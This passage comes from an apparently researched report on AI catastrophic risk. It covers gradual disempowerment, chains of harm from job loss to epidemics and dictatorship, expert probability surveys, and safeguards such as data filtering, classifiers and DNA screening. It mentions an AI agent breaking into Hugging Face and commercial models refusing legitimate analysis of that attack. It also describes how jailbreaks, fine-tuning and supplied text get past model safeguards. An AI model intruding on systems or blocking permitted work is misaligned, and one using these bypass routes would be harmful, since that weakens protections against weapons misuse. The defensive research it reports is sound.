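Even so, those aristocrats lost power to other people. If a few shareholders keep control of the machines, the result is power concentration, not a loss of control by humanity as a whole. Billions of people without shares might hardly notice the difference, but it affects how long the situation is likely to last, because human rulers quarrel, die and sometimes change their minds.

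### Time to correct course

Companies, governments and public opinion often restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Giving the state power over AI-generated culture, for example, lets it influence what voters believe.

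Yet these connections could also help people recover lost influence. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes and banned much tobacco advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. The connections themselves don't make decline spread more easily than recovery. The argument for lasting decline depends mainly on competition. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that limits AI may become poorer and weaker than one that doesn't. International agreements could reduce that pressure, but every country would be tempted to break them.

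If people lost influence over 30 years, voters would have time for seven elections at four-year intervals, but they might not see the need to act. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but make fewer of the decisions that matter, so the usual economic statistics look excellent. Absolute disempowerment is easier to notice, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. By then, protest might achieve little if machines had replaced the police and the army.

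The argument that oppression could become permanent is that oppressive governments have tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs, but one that didn't need people might survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a strict test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet the test as long as people can take them back.

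Permanence is the least well supported of the five premises. Nobody can observe that a loss will last forever, and a system run by AI could still break down through war or technical failure. But without permanence, the loss would be a very serious political harm, possibly lasting for generations, and not an existential catastrophe.

### Strikes, riots and the fear of AI

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He says that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that they neglect organised conflict, how people interpret what is happening to them, and differences between countries. For example, the European Union's job protections might reduce the harm, while China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He therefore thinks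 a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes and revolutions but expect AI to make them less effective.

People may also react to powerful AI before it exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of such AI. He compares this effect to a bank run, in which customers who fear a bankruptcy withdraw their money and so cause one. With AI, fear could instead prevent the harm, because people who expected mass unemployment might force governments to stop the technology that would have caused it. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, long before it could do most of their work.

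Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and mechanisation continued. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale after the Swing Riots.

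One reply is that strikes and riots would achieve much less once AI could replace both workers and soldiers. Jedlička partly concedes this, accepting that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also warns against assuming that societies will always recover just because they often have so far.

His critique makes an unopposed decline less plausible, but it gives no strong reason to expect the opposition to win. Conflict could also do great damage itself, so a world with more resistance might have fewer slow catastrophes but more sudden ones.

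### From lost jobs to a deadlier epidemic

Harms of one kind can cause harms of another. Chin gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a second-order risk. That instability could in turn lead to biological harm. Suppose AI eliminates millions of office jobs, and people who have lost their careers turn against the government and its expert advisers. When an epidemic begins, fewer of them accept vaccination or stay at home, so the same pathogen kills more people.

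Good historical evidence shows that losing work to machines can cause unrest. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the Swing Riots were more common where farmers had adopted threshing machines, and less common where labourers could find other work. Evidence from modern democracies is less clear. In elections in 20 democracies from 1870 to 2014, Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% after financial crises. Ordinary recessions had no similar effect, so unemployment alone may not be enough to cause such a shift.

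Political instability can weaken the response to an epidemic. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020, even though health workers had an effective vaccine. Armed groups attacked clinics, and Chad Wells and colleagues found that violence reversed earlier progress against the disease. Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed two affected towns and found that about a quarter of people didn't believe the outbreak was real, and that those who distrusted the authorities were less willing to accept a vaccine. Distrust may matter even without violence. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found fewer COVID-19 infections where people trusted their government more.

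The evidence for the links comes from different countries and centuries, and none of these studies follows the whole chain from automation to epidemic deaths. Eastern Congo had suffered decades of war, far worse than the unrest that unemployment usually causes. The chain also depends on an outbreak happening while trust is low.

### From an epidemic to entrenched rule

An epidemic can cause political harm. A government might ban gatherings, track people's phones and rule by decree to stop the disease. If it kept those powers afterwards, it could use them against its opponents until nobody could vote it out.

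Hungary went through the first part of this sequence. In March 2020 its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. This power ended in June, but the government declared a new pandemic emergency in November and replaced it in 2022 with an emergency over the war in Ukraine. Orbán had already been in power for ten years, so the epidemic didn't create his dominance. Surveillance can also be used for more than its original purpose. Singapore introduced a contact-tracing app for COVID-19, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could use its data in criminal investigations. Kasirzadeh cites David Lyon's research on how pandemic measures sped up the adoption of AI-driven monitoring.

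The link from emergency powers to weaker democracy has broader support. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Part of this may be reverse causation, since leaders who want more power have a reason to declare emergencies. Most of the emergencies also had nothing to do with disease, and most democracies gave up their exceptional COVID-19 powers. There is much less evidence for the final link, in which an epidemic leads to a regime that people can't remove.

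Epidemics can also strengthen workers' bargaining power. The Black Death killed so many people in the fourteenth century that surviving English labourers could demand higher wages, despite laws meant to hold wages down. They could do this because landowners needed workers. If AI did most of the work, an epidemic would give its survivors little extra bargaining power.

### Counting a harm that leads to another

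These connections complicate any ranking that scores each harm separately. As a hypothetical example, suppose mass job loss has a 20% chance of happening over 20 years and would do 10 units of direct harm, while an entrenched dictatorship would do 1,000. The dictatorship has a 2% chance of happening without mass job loss and a 12% chance with it.

| Source of expected harm | Calculation | Units |
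|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of job loss | 20% × 10 | 2 |
| Dictatorship, if job loss added no risk | 2% × 1,000 | 20 |
| Added risk of dictatorship from job loss | 20% × 10% × 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | | 42 |

Job loss scores 2 units for its direct effects, and dictatorship scores 40. But preventing job loss would also halve the chance of dictatorship, which would remove another 20 units, for a total of 22. The direct score therefore understates the value of preventing job loss by a factor of eleven.

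Giving job loss a score of 22 corrects this but counts some harm twice. The 20 units of dictatorship risk that come from job loss now appear under both headings, so adding the 40 units for dictatorship gives 62, although the total expected harm is only 42.

To estimate the total damage, an analyst should count each final outcome once. To decide what to prevent, it makes more sense to compare 22 with 40 than to add them. The value of preventing one harm also depends on what people have already done about the others. If new safeguards had already made dictatorship impossible, preventing job loss would remove only 2 units.

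Undercounting mostly affects slow economic and social harms, because much of their damage may eventually be counted under another heading. Kasirzadeh describes a related "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social harms and catastrophes leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. Overlapping outcomes can also be counted twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that disempowerment can overlap with extinction, so it treats the disempowerment of survivors as a distinct outcome.

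The size of the correction depends on how strongly one harm affects the other, which is usually the least certain figure. If mass job loss raised the chance of dictatorship by one percentage point instead of ten, preventing the job loss would remove 4 units of harm instead of 22.

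## How likely each harm is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The probabilities in the job-loss example are made up. Probabilities used to rank real harms must come from base rates, causal models or the judgement of informed people. A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. A causal model splits an outcome into steps and puts a probability on each.

### Counting, modelling and asking

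Base rates work best for events that happen fairly often and in much the same way each time. US unemployment has reached 10% in three separate periods since monthly figures began in 1948, which suggests a roughly one-in-three chance of it happening in any decade. That figure is useful for estimating the risk of temporary unemployment, but almost no help in estimating the risk of a permanent halving of wages. Coups also have a long record, but nearly all the successful ones were in poorer countries and relied on human soldiers.

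Laplace's rule of succession is a common starting point for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, the chance of at least one in the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). Eighty years without a large deliberate epidemic gives 5/86, or 5.8%, for the next five. The rule doesn't include how hard an event would be to bring about, so it gives the same 5.8% for anything else that hasn't happened in those 80 years, including a permanent world dictatorship.

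Causal models suit biological harm best, because biologists know the steps and have tested novices on some of them. But errors in the estimates for each step multiply. The hypothetical attacker without AI had a 1 in 5,000 chance of completing all five steps. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 156. Economists also have models, but their forecasts of how much AI will add to output already differ by a factor of ten.

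Estimates of how likely most political harms are rely on judgement. Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, and whether one happens may depend on what a few people decide in a single week. The other two methods also require judgement, since somebody has to choose which past events count as similar and which numbers go into the model.

### What 272 specialists expected by 2030

Earlier surveys mostly covered AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare separate risks, so their Delphi study includes figures relevant to biological, social and economic harms. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They first rated the risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. Nearly half of the panel worked at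 universities, and only nine members worked at leading AI companies.

The experts estimated the harm from each risk between late 2025 and late 2030 in two scenarios. Organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks in the "business as usual" scenario, and made cost-effective efforts to reduce them in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. A harm counted as a catastrophe, the top level of the five-level scale, if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

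| Risk | Experts in this field | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Roughly 11–19%, inferred | 11% |

Two of these entries are less certain than the others. The 7% comes from PPC Land, a trade publication that misreports the panel's most common worry. For inequality and unemployment, the paper's text gives only the figure with mitigations. It lists the largest falls between the scenarios as 8 to 10 percentage points and doesn't include this risk among them, so the starting figure was probably no higher than about 19%.

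Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. No risk fell below 5%.

The first row is the closest the study comes to biological harm, but it also covers cyberattacks and other weapons. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says the category ranked high because AI is so good at coding and so much infrastructure runs on software, which is an argument about cyberattacks. In a separate 2025 study, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.5% a year, even if AI could match a top team of virologists. That is about 7% over five years, a third of the Delphi study's 21%, for an epidemic that could be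 a tenth as deadly. Quoting 21% as the chance of an engineered pandemic therefore probably overstates what experts believe several times over.

### Whether mitigations work better against weapons

With mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 7 for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the larger falls: the experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or the figures may have fallen further because they started higher. The study's data can't separate these explanations, so the larger fall isn't enough to conclude that weapons are the more fixable problem.

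The proportional falls favour the third explanation. Relative to their starting values, the figures for weapons, power centralisation and false information fell by similar amounts, about 43%, 39% and, if PPC Land's number is right, 45%. The clearest exception is the figure for competitive dynamics, the danger that rival developers or states rush out unsafe systems. It fell by 58%, from 16.6% to 7%. Inequality and unemployment can't have fallen by much more than 42% and may have fallen by far less.

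The experts also had no shared definition of the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because a precise one would have built in assumptions about policy. One expert may therefore have imagined strict controls on DNA orders, and another a few voluntary promises. In effect, the estimates for the second scenario reflect how much the experts trust governments and companies to act sensibly.

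### Taking the 21% apart

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant, which gives 38% over ten years and 69% over 25. These numbers are very high for a category of disaster that includes a million deaths, and there are several reasons to ask how much of the 21% comes from the method.

The interval from 15.1% to 27.5% is a bootstrap interval. The researchers repeatedly drew simulated panels from the experts' answers and measured how much the average varied. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from which experts happened to take part, and would be just as narrow if they were all wrong in the same direction.

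Even on those terms, the order of the first two rows is uncertain. If the two groups of experts had no members in common, the 3-point gap between weapons and power centralisation would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The gap between weapons and false information is 8.2 points, with a margin of nearly 8, so that difference of opinion is probably real, although the two intervals overlap.

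The figures are also averages, which a few high estimates can pull up. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%, even though most of the group thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Something similar may have happened here, because Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Dividing severity into five levels may also have biased the estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed options tend towards equal shares, which here would put 20% on catastrophe. The panel didn't simply split its points evenly, since its average severity for weapons was 3.49 and an even split would give 3. But this tendency could explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe with mitigations was at least 5% for every risk, even exposure to toxic content. If a quarter of the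 experts spread their points evenly and everyone else gave catastrophe no chance at all, the average would be 5%.

The estimates may also be skewed by who answered. The researchers could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI have more reason to spend time on three rounds of questions about it. If the fifth who responded gave an average of 21% and the rest would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8.2%. Nobody knows what the rest would have said, and some may have declined because they were too busy working on these dangers.

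Having experts rate only the risks in their own fields has advantages, because a virologist, for example, is unlikely to know much about wages. But people tend to choose a field because they think it matters, and the 84 who rated weapons were not the same group as the 66 who rated inequality. A difference between two risks' ratings may therefore partly reflect a difference between professions. All the experts also saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. The first two therefore rank high even when experts from other fields are included.

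### Eighteen risks of 10%

The separate estimates should not be used to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the categories overlap and the underlying events may interact. Saeri and colleagues did not assess any joint probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but no expert gave that figure.

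A single disaster could count under several headings, as with a virus that a chatbot helps someone make. If every catastrophe counted under the highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the same as the estimate for that risk alone. The study is therefore consistent with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to near certainty.

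The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established approaches to risk. For comparison, the US Bureau of Reclamation treats a yearly chance of dam failure above 1 in 10,000 as grounds for action. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times that threshold. Even if the panel's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 20 times the threshold.

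But dam engineers can base their estimates on inspections and a long record of failures. The Delphi paper cautions in a footnote that its averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a convenient line for comparing risks. Small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across that line. The comparison with dams is a good reason to examine these dangers more closely, but it does not justify treating 18 of them as having failed a safety test.

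### A second panel with lower odds

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a different group of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public, gave estimates in May and June 2026. Among other things, they estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, which covers almost all the outcomes in the Delphi question. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

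The broader outcome must be more probable, because it includes any single event that kills a million people as well as a train crash that kills 60. Yet the experts gave such an event only a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, assuming one happens at all, which works out at about 16% overall. The Delphi panel gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, by 2030. Even if the one in four is the overall chance, it is only four percentage points higher, which leaves little probability for the other 23 risks.

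The most likely explanation is that the Delphi experts were also counting harm that doesn't come from a single event. They were allowed to count intangible damage, such as a surveillance state, and losses that build up slowly. Cybercrime shows how much slow losses could matter. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. If AI progresses slowly, the institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating for the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, the losses reported in the US alone would meet the financial test for catastrophe, even if nobody died.

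The same problem is worse for economic harm. A Delphi panellist quoted by PPC Land pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lost one year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if everyone else gained. By that reasoning, a year's lost work for two million such workers would be a $100 billion catastrophe. An expert who counted gross losses this way could easily have put the chance of a catastrophe above 50%, while one who counted net losses could have put it near zero. The panel's 11% for inequality and unemployment probably mixes the two kinds of estimate.

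### Higher thresholds and political harm

Probabilities are much lower when the question is only about deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave different answers for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

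| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Any single probability of an AI catastrophe therefore depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become, and two people can disagree about the danger merely because their forecasts differ.

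Forecasters can also disagree about what "AI-related" means. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so widespread that it will play a part in any future catastrophe, while others treated dangers such as nuclear war as separate from AI. If both sides in a war use AI to choose targets, the first group may count all the deaths as AI-related and the second group may count none of them.

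The institute asked an unusually concrete question about political harm, which was how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040, but with rapid AI progress gave a 25% chance that it would reach four or more and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. These two probabilities are consistent with each other. If each of the other eight countries independently had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of at least two doing so would be 25%, and the chance of at least three would be about 6%.

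This is better evidence about political harm than the Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation, because people will be able to check it. But the index doesn't show whether AI helped a country become authoritarian, or whether the new rulers could ever be removed.

### What AI researchers say when asked differently

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One randomly chosen group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. If a small change in wording can double the estimate, there isn't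 much point in arguing over whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

The same researchers also rated how much concern various outcomes deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and 71% for worse economic inequality. False information ranked well ahead of engineered viruses here but clearly behind weapons in the Delphi study. These results are compatible because concern ratings can reflect harm that is almost certain but moderate, while the Delphi figures cover only catastrophic harm.

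In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, published in March 2026, only 3% named existential risk in answer to an open question. An open question measures what comes to mind first, so this result doesn't show that hardly any AI researchers believe in the danger. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well write "job losses" or "fake news", because these are happening already.

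The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, shows how much answers to the same question depend on who is asked. Saeri and colleagues cite it for a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, with or without AI, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.8%.

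That 3% is about 0.04% a year. The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is more than 100 times as high, mostly because the two define the outcome differently. The tournament's outcome requires about 800 million deaths from one kind of weapon, while the Delphi outcome covers many kinds and requires a million deaths or $100 billion.

There is no single expert ranking of biological, social and economic harm by likelihood, because the order depends on how severe the harm must be to count. At low thresholds, social and economic harm are close to certain, because some of both has already happened, and serious biological harm is much less likely. At a threshold of $100 billion, all three may be about equally likely, though setting the threshold in money overstates the likelihood of economic harm. An epidemic could cause hundreds of millions of deaths directly, while lost jobs or lost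 elections could cause that many only indirectly.

### Experts, superforecasters and their records

One way to choose between experts and superforecasters is to check which group has been right. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. Superforecasters have also been well calibrated on questions about elections, wars and prices over periods of about a year.

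The superforecasters' record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other tests, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' low estimates of danger should be preferred by default, because people who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to fear it.

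Predicting how soon a machine will solve olympiad problems is a different skill from predicting whether anyone will use it to start an epidemic, so being right about the first doesn't prove the experts right about harm. The institute found that forecasters who had done better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

More discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement either. In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debate for eight weeks. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups expected fairly similar things over the next few years, so events before 2030 may not settle the argument.

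Small probabilities are almost impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second will then have the better score. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested even this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did.

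### Whether to use numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that AI that could end civilisation would be unlike anything before it, so there is no suitable set of past events to count. There is also no accepted theory for calculating the risk, like the one astronomers use for asteroids, and forecasters have no track record on events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are guesses that look like measurements, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of them.

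John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of events such as a European war. He accepted that people still have to act, but he objected that they act as though they had calculated the probabilities.

The usual defence of numerical estimates is that vague words are worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers at least let people discover that they disagree. A government that spends nothing on a danger is also acting as if its probability were very low, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

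Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the decision. An epidemic that kills 2 million people would cost $28.4 trillion, according to earlier calculations. If a $1 billion programme could halve the chance of such an epidemic, it would be worth the money at any probability above about 1 in 14,000. Nearly everyone who has offered an estimate for the coming decades puts the probability above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect whether to fund the programme. It would be more useful to debate how much the programme would reduce the risk.

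By contrast, the quality of the estimates matters a great deal in deciding whether to ban the release of the most capable models. A ban could cost trillions of dollars in lost medicines and output, so it might be clearly right if the yearly risk were 4.6% and clearly wrong if it were 0.04%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, but it applies to the low estimate as well as the high one. If nobody can show which is correct, a government that allows the release is accepting a risk of unknown size.

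## What has been shown to reduce each kind of harm

The case for a $1 billion programme against epidemics depends more on whether the programme works than on the exact probability of an epidemic. Because nobody can count the engineered epidemics a safeguard has prevented, researchers measure whether it makes one of the steps in causing an epidemic harder. For example, they test what information a model can provide or count how many suspicious DNA orders a supplier catches. For social harm, they can measure what people believe and share, but rarely whether a democracy is safer. The evidence is best for economic harm, because economists have run decades of trials that gave randomly chosen people training or money. But those trials took place in economies where most adults who wanted work could find it.

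### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed leaving the most dangerous papers out of the text that developers use for training, so that models don't learn their contents. It estimated that removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk.

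In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several models from scratch. Their simplest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents, including many harmless ones. A more careful version, used later in training, passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier that restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

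The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, and about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of other subjects. When researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering held up through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to suppress dangerous answers, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid the best of these earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtering.

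Filtering keeps a model from learning certain information, but the model can still use that information if it is supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a model that can search the web could make up for what it never learned. Adding one of the older safeguards helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

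The experiment was also small. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than leading systems have, and it tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan a project. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so it is unclear how well a large model would resist an attacker with more money. Several leading developers say they also filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

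### Blocking dangerous conversations

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also check every conversation with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the questions and answers and stop an exchange that looks dangerous. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic made 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a version of Claude into giving forbidden information. Classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used about 24% more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to try, and four of the 339 participants got past every level of the test.

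Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, also co-wrote a "pre-mortem" on AI-enabled terrorism, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. It imagines that a terrorist attack has already happened, one large enough to pass the thresholds for casualties or damage in California's law, and works out how it came about. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says that developers can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so, by combining filtered training data, refusal training, classifiers and user monitoring. He expects a major attack to involve either a closed model whose developer didn't take these precautions or a model that anyone can download.

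Even the best-known developers guard against some kinds of attack better than others. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for attacks such as bombings in American cities from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. These were conventional attacks, so the result is only weak evidence about the biological filters, which are usually stricter.

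Developers can also limit who uses a model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-6. That lets them check a laboratory's credentials once instead of judging the purpose of every question. But customers can resell access, as Anthropic found with a service that passed Claude on to life scientists.

Strict filters can block legitimate users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to help the company's staff analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran a downloadable model on their own machines. Scientists studying a dangerous outbreak could have the same problem.

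### Checking orders for DNA

An attacker also needs physical material. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if something matches. This screening is voluntary. Gammack, writing from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that checks cost money and delay orders, so a supplier that skips them can win business from one that doesn't.

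Two experiments tested how well screening works. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. Better software can therefore detect many of the AI-redesigned proteins that would otherwise be missed, provided that suppliers use it.

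The US government made screening compulsory for some buyers on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Esvelt welcomes them but points out that they don't cover privately funded buyers or sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that they apply only to new machines, only in the United States, and only to one of several ways of obtaining a pathogen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make the policy work, hasn't received enough money for it.

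NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could cover the remaining buyers by passing an existing bill. Senators from both parties introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and it went to a committee. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would make the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their own companies are not the ones the rule is aimed at, but suppliers such as Gammack's, which would have to do the screening, also want it.

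Screening of nucleic acid orders could spread abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this pressure to work alongside separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so the Belfer Center proposes a central system that could spot a dangerous sequence ordered in parts from several companies. It also proposes licences for sensitive laboratory equipment.

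*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker needs only one supplier that would miss it, which is presumably why another target is to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers those are.

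### Limiting an epidemic that has already begun

Preparedness works whether an epidemic comes from an attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. A later estimate by John Ioannidis and colleagues was lower, at 2.5 million deaths prevented up to October 2024, because it used different assumptions about how deadly the infection was and how well the vaccines worked. Even the lower estimate exceeds the 2 million deaths in the hypothetical epidemic.

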